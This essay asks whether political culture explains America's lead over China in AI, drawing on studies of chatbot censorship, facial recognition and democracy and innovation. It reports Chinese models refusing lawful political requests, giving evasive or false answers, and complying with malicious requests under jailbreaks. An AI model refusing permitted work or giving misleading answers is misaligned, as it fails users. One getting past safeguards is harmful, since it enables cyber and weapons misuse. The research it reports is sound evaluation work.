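China's rules for companion chatbots, in force since 15 July 2026, go well beyond US federal law. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must assess a service's safety before launch and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger. If users show signs of addiction, companies must remind them every two hours how long they have been chatting. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it.

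California has a similar law, which requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take a break every three hours and lets injured users sue. The Chinese fines are at most 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, so the power to suspend a service is the more serious threat.

The same Chinese rules forbid companion chatbots from promoting "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. They also require companies to keep network logs and collect emergency contacts. Parents may welcome much of this, but the rules give the state more control over private conversations, and families cannot have the protections for children without the political controls.

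### How much Chinese models censor

Pan and Xu measured censorship in a peer-reviewed study in *PNAS Nexus*. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. The subjects came from earlier research on censorship, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent.

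Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models.

Chinese training data could explain part of this, since the text on China's internet is already censored. But Chinese models also refused many questions in English, and the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive subjects, so general weakness can't be the main reason. Pan and Xu warn that they haven't proved that regulation causes the refusals, and three of the four Chinese models they tested date from 2023.

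NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives DeepSeek V3.1's rate as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

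Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The 26 percent can't be compared with DeepSeek's 12 percent, because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. CAISI tested only for Chinese propaganda, so a low score doesn't show that an American model is politically neutral.

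Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the place names, and gave all the versions to four Chinese and four American models in English. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models refused.

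| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86 | 24 | 29 |
| American | 23 | 0 | 0.3 |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused to help and recommended official channels.

The Chinese models also refused 24 percent of requests to express support for the government and 54 percent of requests to organise other people in support of it. The higher rate for organising makes more sense if the aim is to prevent people from organising independently, which earlier research found to be a priority of China's internet censors. Concern for the government's reputation alone would not explain refusing to help with a rally in its favour.

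The models went further than that aim requires, because they also refused 42 percent of requests that only asked them to express criticism. Misclassification doesn't explain these refusals, since three of the four models correctly labelled such criticism as harmless 95 percent of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. The fourth refused some of the classification tasks. A company that fears punishment for allowing too much, but not for blocking too much, would probably make its model refuse about the same requests.

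The gap between China and other countries was smaller for requests in Chinese, at about 20 percentage points instead of 62. Evasive answers made up 23 percent of the total in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. A test that counts only refusals would miss much of the censorship that Chinese users encounter.

American models have the problem too, with a 23 percent refusal rate for China. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found the same pattern and linked it to state media. A government that controls much of what is published in a language can influence models trained on that language anywhere, without giving their developers orders.

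### Whether censorship lowers general ability

Censorship could make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Strict filters remove useful training data along with the forbidden material, and training a model to avoid certain subjects could make it more evasive in general.

The test scores show no large effect from censorship. The most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by December 2025 was R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek's R1. It beat the less censored original on seven of eight benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese, but it scored 93.1 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with 91.8 percent for GPT-5. These models might have done better without censorship, but ordinary progress outweighed any penalty.

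A better test compares the same model with and without the censorship. Perplexity, an American search company, came close to this in February 2025 when it retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored subjects. The retrained version, R1 1776, scored nearly the same as the original in mathematics and reasoning. This shows that removing censorship after training does little to improve these scores, but it can't measure how much filtering the original training data weakened the model.

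Some evidence suggests that Chinese models can perform worse when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19 percent of ordinary cases, but in 27 percent when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, even though the location was irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of political training, but it tested only one Chinese model closely and couldn't inspect how DeepSeek had trained it.

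It is also unclear how easily other developers can remove the censorship. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a model distilled from one of DeepSeek's acknowledged that China had interned Uyghurs, while the original had claimed that there was no evidence. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, however, concluded that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's narratives. Both could be right, since retraining a model thoroughly can change more than only adding instructions.

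Censorship therefore can't explain much of the American lead in mathematics or programming. It does make Chinese models worse for historians, journalists and anyone else who needs accurate information about Chinese politics, but the standard benchmarks contain few questions about that subject.

### Safety testing before release

Chinese models refuse too many political requests, but they often answer dangerous ones that they should refuse. In 2026, the non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology that could help someone make a weapon. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Z.ai hadn't published a safety framework for GLM-5.2.

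Other tests gave similar results. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The contrast with political requests is especially clear in Moonshot's models. Kimi K2.6 refused to help with a lawful petition in China, while the safeguards of its successor, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting cyber attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

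Chinese law helps explain this. The national standard lists 31 risks without naming biological weapons or hacking. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. That focus may be changing. The regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, covers AI agents and open-source models, and Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release.

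Refusals matter less for open-weight models, whether Chinese or American, because anyone who downloads one can train the safeguards away. Closed models have weaknesses too. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on almost any request to xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can repair a closed model after learning of a jailbreak, whereas it can't recall an open one.

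A model that refuses everything related to hacking also frustrates people who defend computers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos doubts that the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger, because criminals can change their methods within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Western governments can't take much credit for the safer behaviour of American models, since the companies do most of the testing. The US government has also been slow to publish its tests of Chinese models. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months.

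### Face recognition in Xinjiang and in the West

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for known faces with similar numbers. The technique is much the same everywhere, but the countries differ in whom the police look for and what they do after a match.

Most of China's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority, live in Xinjiang, where police have combined face recognition with data from checkpoints, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app for its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The system flagged people for investigation because of lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding their neighbours.

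According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to camps for what they called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

Police elsewhere in China used cameras to find Uyghurs by their appearance. The New York Times reported in 2019 that software in the city of Sanmenxia had checked 500,000 times in one month whether people were Uyghurs. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity. This evidence is several years old, and China makes it very hard for outsiders to learn how the systems work today.

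Since 2025, US immigration officers have also checked faces on the street with an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with about 200 million government photographs. According to internal documents published by the news site 404 Media, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said officials had told Congress that an officer could trust a match over a birth certificate.

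American police departments use facial recognition to search for suspects in databases such as Clearview AI's, which contains billions of photographs collected from the internet without asking the people in them. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests that followed false matches. London police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result.

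The EU's AI Act forbids most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing children or terrorists. Even then, police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The Act doesn't apply to national security, so it leaves intelligence services free to do more.

Western governments therefore use some of the same tools as China, and free societies do carry out mass surveillance, as the millions of scans in London show. The American app also affects many people whom nobody suspects of a crime. But the two sides aren't equivalent, because no Western government is known to have used AI to select members of an ethnic minority for mass internment.

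### What people can do about abuse

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is stricter on companies than any US federal privacy law, and allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual turnover. In 2022 the regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion under this and two other laws. Individuals can also sue. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for demanding face scans from visitors, and in 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his data and pay him 1,038 yuan.

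The same law does little to restrain the state. Police don't need a person's consent when they carry out their legal duties. If a government body breaks the law, its superiors tell it to correct the mistake and may discipline the staff responsible. Chinese citizens can sue officials in some cases, but the Communist Party controls the courts, and no Uyghur is known to have used them to stop the surveillance in Xinjiang.

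People can also sue Chinese AI companies over harm, but they have to show the company was at fault. The Supreme People's Court confirmed this for generative AI in autumn 2026, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The court wants stricter rules for robots.

In the West, people have won cases against the police over face recognition. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from the area, in 2020 after a false match, and the city paid him $300,000 four years later. Detroit also agreed not to arrest anyone based on face recognition alone. In Britain, Ed Bridges persuaded the Court of Appeal in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, although the police later resumed using it under new rules.

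The press and elections provide other remedies. In 2013 newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal that the US government was secretly collecting records of almost every American's phone calls. An appeals court found the programme illegal, and Congress ended it in 2015. In 2019 San Francisco's elected supervisors banned the city's police from using face recognition. A Chinese newspaper that published secret government documents would risk closure, and its journalists would risk prison. Chinese voters also can't replace the Party that runs the police.

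These remedies are slow and don't reach everyone. The phone programme ran for years before the public learned of it, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that even a rich company can win in one court and lose in another. Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government in January 2026 over its use of Mobile Fortify and other tactics. But an immigrant arrested after a false match can't vote in federal elections, may be unable to afford a lawyer, and may be out of the country before a court hears the case.

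## Testing whether political culture explains the difference

Western countries limit their police and censors more than China does, but that doesn't prove the limits produce better AI. The causal claim is that China's best models would now be closer to America's if China, with the same population, had had American political institutions for the past few decades.

Nobody can rerun history, so evidence that political culture explains the lead has to be indirect. If this explanation is right, freer countries should have better AI than less free countries of similar size and wealth. A country should gain ground when it becomes freer and lose ground when it becomes less free. Researchers should be able to show the mechanism at work in real laboratories. Part of the lead should also remain after accounting for other differences, such as chips and money.

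Controlling for other differences can also hide a real effect. Suppose freedom helps only by attracting investors, whose money buys chips. A comparison of two countries with equal numbers of chips would then show no benefit from freedom, because it leaves out the extra chips that freedom brought in. The direct effect of freedom is the difference that remains when chips, money and people are equal. The total effect also includes the effect of any chips, money and people that freedom attracted.

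### The case that freedom helps

The philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), held that nobody can prove a scientific theory true. Science advances because people propose bold ideas and others try to refute them. Scientists are as attached to their own ideas as anyone else, so corrections have to come from rivals who are free to criticise. A government that punishes criticism will keep its mistakes longer.

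The usual example of ideology damaging science is Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics. He won Stalin's support, and in 1948 the authorities suppressed genetics in research and teaching, which set Soviet biology back by decades. Yet in the same period Soviet physicists built a hydrogen bomb and Soviet engineers launched the first satellite. The Soviet Communist Party had a doctrine about heredity, but it needed physicists to build bombs. China's Communist Party has a doctrine about the Tiananmen Square protests, but none about technical design choices such as how many expert subnetworks a language model should contain.

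Property is central to the argument of *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. What they call inclusive institutions protect property and let newcomers compete, while extractive ones let a small group take what others produce. New technology ruins old businesses, so rulers who depend on those businesses have a reason to block it. People also have less reason to invent if officials can seize the profits. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that a dictatorship's economy can grow quickly by adopting existing technology, but they expect that growth to stop when the country has to invent its own.

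Chinese entrepreneurs have had a clear warning of this kind. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within days they stopped the stock-market launch of his payments company, Ant, and Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Yet Alibaba later built the Qwen models, and other entrepreneurs founded DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023. The warning may have discouraged some people from starting companies, but not enough to keep China far from the frontier.

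The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen explained why a ruler might knowingly choose slower progress. In the model in *Democracy, Technological Change and Economic Growth*, a dictator wants to consume and to stay in office. Restricting civil liberties and the spread of information protects the dictator's position but slows technological change. Suppose that without restrictions the economy yields the dictator 100, with a 50 percent chance of staying in power to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 50. With tight restrictions the economy yields only 70, but the chance of staying in power rises to 90 percent, so the expected gain is 63. The dictator therefore chooses the restrictions, even though they make the country poorer.

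Knutsen also found that technology changed faster in democracies, using data that in some cases go back to the early nineteenth century. The Loop's *Playing the long game*, a version of the argument for general readers, adds that even autocrats who want growth may fail to find good policies because their advisers are afraid to voice controversial ideas.

However, a dictator gains most by restricting only the information that threatens the regime. China's chatbot rules, which exempt research and limit how many harmless questions a chatbot may refuse, look like an attempt to do this. If officials can restrict information this narrowly, the harm to AI research should be much smaller than Knutsen's model suggests for technology in general.

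Yasheng Huang of MIT argues from Chinese history in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), where EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology. Huang contrasts scale, a state's ability to make everyone act together, with scope, the variety of ideas in a society. He argues that the imperial civil service exam increased scale but reduced scope by making ambitious men spend their youth memorising the same classics. In his database of historical inventions, China was most inventive between the Han and Sui dynasties, from 220 to 581, when it was politically divided.

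Huang argues that after 1978 China stayed autocratic but borrowed scope from abroad, through Hong Kong's courts and financial markets and through collaboration with foreign universities. AI fits this account well. Moonshot's founder earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh, and the researchers in Beijing who invented residual networks worked for Microsoft. Huang's theory implies that China will slow down as it cuts these ties. China's travel restrictions on AI specialists test this prediction, but they are too recent to have had much effect on today's models.

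### Cross-country tests of Popper's idea

*Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) tested the "Popper hypothesis" on 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. It measured innovation by the number of patents, how often other patents cited them, and how original they were.

Democracies do innovate more than autocracies, but they also tend to be richer and better educated. Gao and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels:

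effect = change in countries that became democratic − change in countries that did not

If patents rose by 50 percent in countries that became democratic and by 40 percent in the others, the estimated effect of democracy would be 10 percentage points. The method cancels out the effects of a country's permanent features, such as its location, and of a worldwide boom in patents. Gao and colleagues found that democracy had no direct positive effect on any of their three measures.

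This is strong evidence against a simple version of the popular view, but not conclusive. The method relies on countries that changed their political system, and many of those had few patents beforehand. New habits of argument may also take generations to develop. In *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues used a different statistical method to study 132 countries between 1980 and 2017 and found that democracy did promote innovation. But they counted applications for both patents and trademarks, and a new trademark may protect only a brand name.

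Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, looked for indirect effects that might explain the conflicting results. They followed 121 countries from 2000 to 2010 and counted the US patents granted to each country's inventors. Democracy was associated with freer markets and a freer press, but only the freer press was associated with more patents. If a country moved from −6 to 6 on a democracy scale of −10 to 10, the freer flow of information would raise its patents by about 5.9 percent.

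On that scale, China scored −7 in those years and the United States scored 10. That difference would correspond to about 8 percent more patents. An effect on patents may not carry over to AI models, but one of this size would be very hard to detect beside a seven- to ninefold advantage in computing power.

In the same study, a higher democracy score went with fewer patents, apart from its effect through markets and information. Those indirect benefits made up for only 16 percent of the loss. Few countries change their political system within 11 years, so the estimate depends on a small number of cases. The result doesn't justify concluding that democracy harms innovation, but the data give little support to the idea that it helps much.

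Academic freedom is more consistently linked to innovation. *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) covers 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. Countries with more academic freedom filed more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. This could be partly because wealth helps countries both sustain academic freedom and equip inventors.

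| Study | Countries | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156 | 1964 to 2010 | Democracy has no direct positive effect |
| Wang and colleagues | 132 | 1980 to 2017 | Democracy has a positive effect |
| Yoon and colleagues | 121 | 2000 to 2010 | Democracy has a small positive effect through the free flow of information |
| Audretsch and colleagues | 157 | 1900 to 2015 | Academic freedom goes with more patents and more citations |

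None of these studies measured AI, and frontier AI research has largely moved from universities to companies. The leading American labs keep their important methods secret by choice, while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of theirs despite censorship. Chinese labs may therefore find it easier than American labs to criticise each other's technical ideas openly, as Popper valued, even though Chinese researchers can't criticise their government.

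### How police contracts helped Chinese companies

The best evidence that autocracy can help innovation comes from facial recognition. The software has to learn from huge numbers of faces, and China's police have more pictures of faces than any company. A company that wins a police contract can work with those pictures, then reuse the data or the trained software in products for shops. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

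In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) measured how much this access helps. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the companies' names. They counted the new software that each company registered with the industry ministry, and trained a program to sort it into commercial and government products.

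A police contract brings a company money, a reputation and political connections as well as data. To isolate the effect of data, Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts from places with many high-resolution cameras per person with those from places with few. The first police contract was rich in data for 387 companies and not for 532. They compared how the two groups' output changed after those contracts.

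| Extra products within three years | Number | Increase on earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 1.9 | 20.2 percent |
| Government software | 2.9 | 51.9 percent |

These are the extra gains from a data-rich contract compared with a data-poor one. Government work didn't crowd out commercial work. The companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so they might have grown faster anyway, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. The result also held when the researchers accounted for differences in size and age, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or left out contracts from a company's home province.

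Companies with data-poor police contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products over the same three years, while those with data-rich contracts released about 7.7 more. Access to more data therefore accounts for about a quarter of the larger gain. Much of the rest may come from revenue and experience, which contracts with a democratic government can also provide. The 5.8 figure is less reliable as an estimate of the contracts' effect, because companies may win contracts when they are already about to expand.

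### From unrest to exports

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether political repression stimulates innovation. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 and compared them with local police purchases. When unrest in a place rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more cameras.

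Something else, such as an economic shock, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China to predict where protests would break out. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But that estimate depends partly on a random step in the calculation, and the median over 100 repetitions was 0.24. The effect is probably real but closer in size to the simple estimate.

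The technology also seems to have curbed unrest. Weather that usually goes with unrest had a quarter less effect where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as much effect where they had bought both software and cameras. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

Beraja and colleagues then looked at companies that won their first police contract just after a period of high unrest. Within two years these companies had released about ten more products, a gain of 48.6 percent, and about five of the ten were commercial. Such contracts also raised the chance that a company would start exporting by three to four percentage points, a large increase given that only 1 percent of the group had exported. Companies without contracts didn't seem to suffer.

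The result was weaker in one check, which compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. Police contracts led to about ten more products, but after the researchers adjusted for company and contract size, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, the difference was again about four, but it was significant. They reasonably argue that adjusting for a contract's value removes part of its real effect. Still, this check makes the 48.6 percent figure for the benefit of a politically motivated contract less certain.

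### Why facial recognition may be a special case

Both studies compare Chinese companies only with each other, so they can't show that Chinese facial recognition is better than it would have been if China were a democracy. They also count software products, most of which Beraja and colleagues acknowledge are small inventions, so a high count doesn't show that a country can produce a breakthrough as important as the Transformer.

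A surveillance state is unusually useful to a facial recognition company because it owns the best training data and wants to buy the product. Language models learn mostly from text and from problems whose answers a computer can check, and street cameras don't supply either. The police also pay for better face recognition, while censors make chatbot companies do extra work that few customers want.

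The surveillance industry may have helped China's language models indirectly by training researchers. Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax, was previously a vice-president of SenseTime, a facial recognition company. Xiangyu Zhang, the chief scientist of StepFun, came from SenseTime's competitor Megvii. Police contracts helped pay for the industry where they gained experience, but nobody has measured how much this contributed to Chinese language models.

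Democracies can use the same methods. Beraja and colleagues mention health records and satellite images as other valuable data that governments hold, and Britain's health service has plenty of health records. *AI-tocracy* compares Chinese contracts with the American military research that led to the internet. The studies support the view that a state can stimulate innovation by sharing data and buying products, but they don't show that the state has to be a dictatorship.

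### Engineers and lawyers

Dan Wang draws a different political contrast in *Breakneck* (2025), between China as an engineering state that tries to solve problems by building and the United States as a lawyerly society that is good at stopping things. In 2002, all nine members of the Chinese Communist Party's highest committee had trained as engineers. Every Democratic nominee for president or vice president from 1984 to 2020 had attended law school.

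California's voters approved a high-speed railway in 2008, the year China began building one between Beijing and Shanghai. The Chinese line opened in 2011, and the Californian one still carries no passengers. But Wang also blames the engineering state for the one-child policy and the harshest Covid lockdowns. He says officials treated people as another quantity to control, and lawyers might have slowed or stopped both policies.

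This contrast explains China's power stations and factory robots better than it explains who has the best models. Local objections delay some American data centres, as one would expect in a lawyerly society, but xAI built its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days. Investors may also be more willing to fund such projects where courts protect their property. Wang's account shows that "political culture" covers several things with opposite effects, since the legal rights that protect an AI company from the state also let its neighbours sue to stop a power line.

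### Europe as a comparison

Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, gave Canada 97 points out of 100 in its 2025 report. Britain got 92, France 89, the United States 84 and China 9. Neither Britain nor France has an independent company at the frontier of AI. If freedom were the main cause of success in AI, both should be well ahead of China and perhaps ahead of the United States.

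| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Share of the computing power in known large AI clusters, 2025 | About 75 percent | About 15 percent | Less than 10 percent |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | At least $13 billion |
| Lag behind the best American model on Arena, March 2026 | None | About 5 months | About 11 months |

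Stanford HAI counted the models and the investment. The European investment figure includes only Britain, Sweden, France and Germany. Epoch AI estimated the American and Chinese shares of computing power, and the remaining 10 percent covers Europe and the rest of the world. The last row converts Arena ratings into months using the same rough method as before. France's Mistral is about 85 points behind the leader.

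Europe attracted more private investment than China in 2024 but produced a fifth as many notable models. Private investment doesn't include the company profits and state funds that Chinese labs also use, so Europe probably had less money in total. European AI papers are cited about as often as American ones, so Europe isn't short of ideas, but it has trouble keeping its successful companies. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the EU in 2024 that 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had become worth a billion dollars, and that 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi also found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which is a serious disadvantage for anyone who runs a data centre.

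Regulation may have contributed to Europe's lag, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when Europe was already far behind. Defenders of the popular view often argue that Europe regulates too much and so lacks the kind of freedom that matters. This replaces a claim about political culture with one about economic policy, and a government can combine light regulation with censorship. Yoon and colleagues give the example of Singapore, which has some of the world's most market-friendly institutions but restricts information.

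A weaker version of the claim is that political freedom is necessary for leading in AI but not sufficient. Europe's lag doesn't refute this, because Europe has the freedom but lacks other things it needs to lead. China is a better test because it lacks that freedom, and its best models have been only months behind. If freedom is necessary, it may be necessary only to close that remaining gap.

### China's changing lag

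Freedom House gave China 9 points in every report from 2021 to 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, China's lag on Epoch AI's index ranged from four to 14 months. Political institutions that hardly changed can't explain why the lag varied so much, although they could help explain why China never caught up.

The United States' Freedom House score fell from 94 to 83 over the decade to 2020, while its companies were building their lead in language models. This is the opposite of what would happen if AI progress simply rose and fell with political freedom. It doesn't show that losing freedom helped, since institutions can take decades to affect research.

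Political control did slow China down in at least one case. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after the authorities had approved it. For those five and a half months, Baidu had fewer users to learn from, while anyone in America could use ChatGPT. But Baidu's researchers could still train new models during the delay, and hundreds of Chinese services have since gone through the approval process.

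### Compute, capital, immigration and an early start

At the growth rate assumed earlier, China's shortage of computing power would by itself produce a lag of 11 to 18 months, depending on whether the American advantage is 3.5 to 1 or 8 to 1. The average lag between 2023 and 2025 was only seven. A political handicap could still exist if copying from American companies hid it. Leaving other factors aside,

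political handicap = actual lag − lag expected from compute + months saved by copying

With these numbers, there is a handicap left for politics to explain only if copying saves China more than four months at the smaller advantage, or more than 11 at the larger. DeepSeek's researchers thought distillation alone saved their company three to six months. A political handicap of a few months is therefore possible, but it isn't needed to explain the figures.

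This calculation covers only the direct effect. Free societies may also deserve credit for the chips themselves, since companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands developed much of the technology under democratic governments. But Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983, when South Korea was under military rule. Taiwan's government put up nearly half the money for TSMC, which began in February 1987, five months before martial law ended there. Democracy therefore doesn't explain how these two chip industries began, but it may have contributed to their later success, since both countries became freer as the industries grew.

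The supply of capital is more plausibly linked to political culture. Investors put billions into an American start-up partly because they trust the courts to protect their shares, and Jack Ma's experience shows what they fear in China. But European courts protect investors too, and the United States also has a huge single market, large pension funds that invest in start-ups, and older technology companies with enormous profits to spend.

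Immigration is the best candidate for an indirect effect, because repression can drive talented people abroad. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, found that patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the fields of Jewish chemists who had fled Nazi Germany, compared with the fields of other German chemists. In a milder example from AI, between two free countries, AlexNet co-creator Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked the military funding of American AI research.

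Most of the Chinese researchers in the 2019 conference sample who had come to the United States were still there six years later. The data track where they went but don't include their reasons. High pay and good laboratories attract people, and so does free speech. Political freedom also doesn't guarantee openness to immigrants. Japan is a free country but has long admitted few of them, and the United States is now making entry harder without having changed its constitution.

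An early start helped American companies win customers, whose revenue pays for their next models. But China didn't start very late. In June 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT came out, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The model had little effect on the field. Google also missed an early opportunity when it invented the Transformer but let OpenAI release the first hugely popular chatbot. So Wu Dao's lack of influence may not be due to a state-backed institute caring more about size than usefulness.

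Europe makes it possible to check these explanations against a second ranking.

| Explanation | The United States ahead of China | China ahead of Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Freer political culture | Fits | Does not fit |
| More computing power | Fits | Fits |
| More private investment | Fits | Does not fit on the 2024 figures |
| More immigrant researchers | Fits | Does not fit |
| Earlier start | Fits | Does not fit, since DeepMind began in 2010 |

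Only computing power fits both rankings. Two comparisons can't prove that it is the main cause, and several causes may work together. China's many home-grown researchers, for example, could make up for its lack of immigrant ones. But anyone who argues that political culture is the main cause has to explain why it accounts for the gap between America and China but not the gap between China and Europe.

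### Pace and direction

The evidence that political culture affects what people build with AI is much stronger than the evidence that it affects how fast a country's AI improves. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refuse to help with peaceful political activity far more often when it is set in China, and the rules that encourage such refusals are public. *AI-tocracy* adds good evidence that unrest leads Chinese police to buy more facial recognition. Cross-country studies disagree about whether political culture affects the speed of improvement, and Europe's weakness and China's changing lag both count against a large effect.

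Politics doesn't explain every difference in the direction of AI development. Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to make small, cheap models when they lack chips, and to develop robots when they have so many factories to sell them to. Western governments also steer AI towards surveillance and war by funding those uses. The clearest political difference is in what companies may refuse to build and what their products may output about the government.

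The direction of AI research can eventually affect its pace, because an engineer who works on cameras isn't working on language. In *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, an earlier version of their study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI could promote growth but also distort innovation and draw resources away from other work. Chinese investors and researchers put much effort into facial recognition in the late 2010s, while OpenAI was concentrating on text. That may be one reason American companies developed large language models first. *AI-tocracy* can't settle this, because it followed only facial recognition companies and couldn't detect losses in other kinds of AI. A study of where Chinese engineers worked before and after the surveillance boom could show whether those losses occurred.
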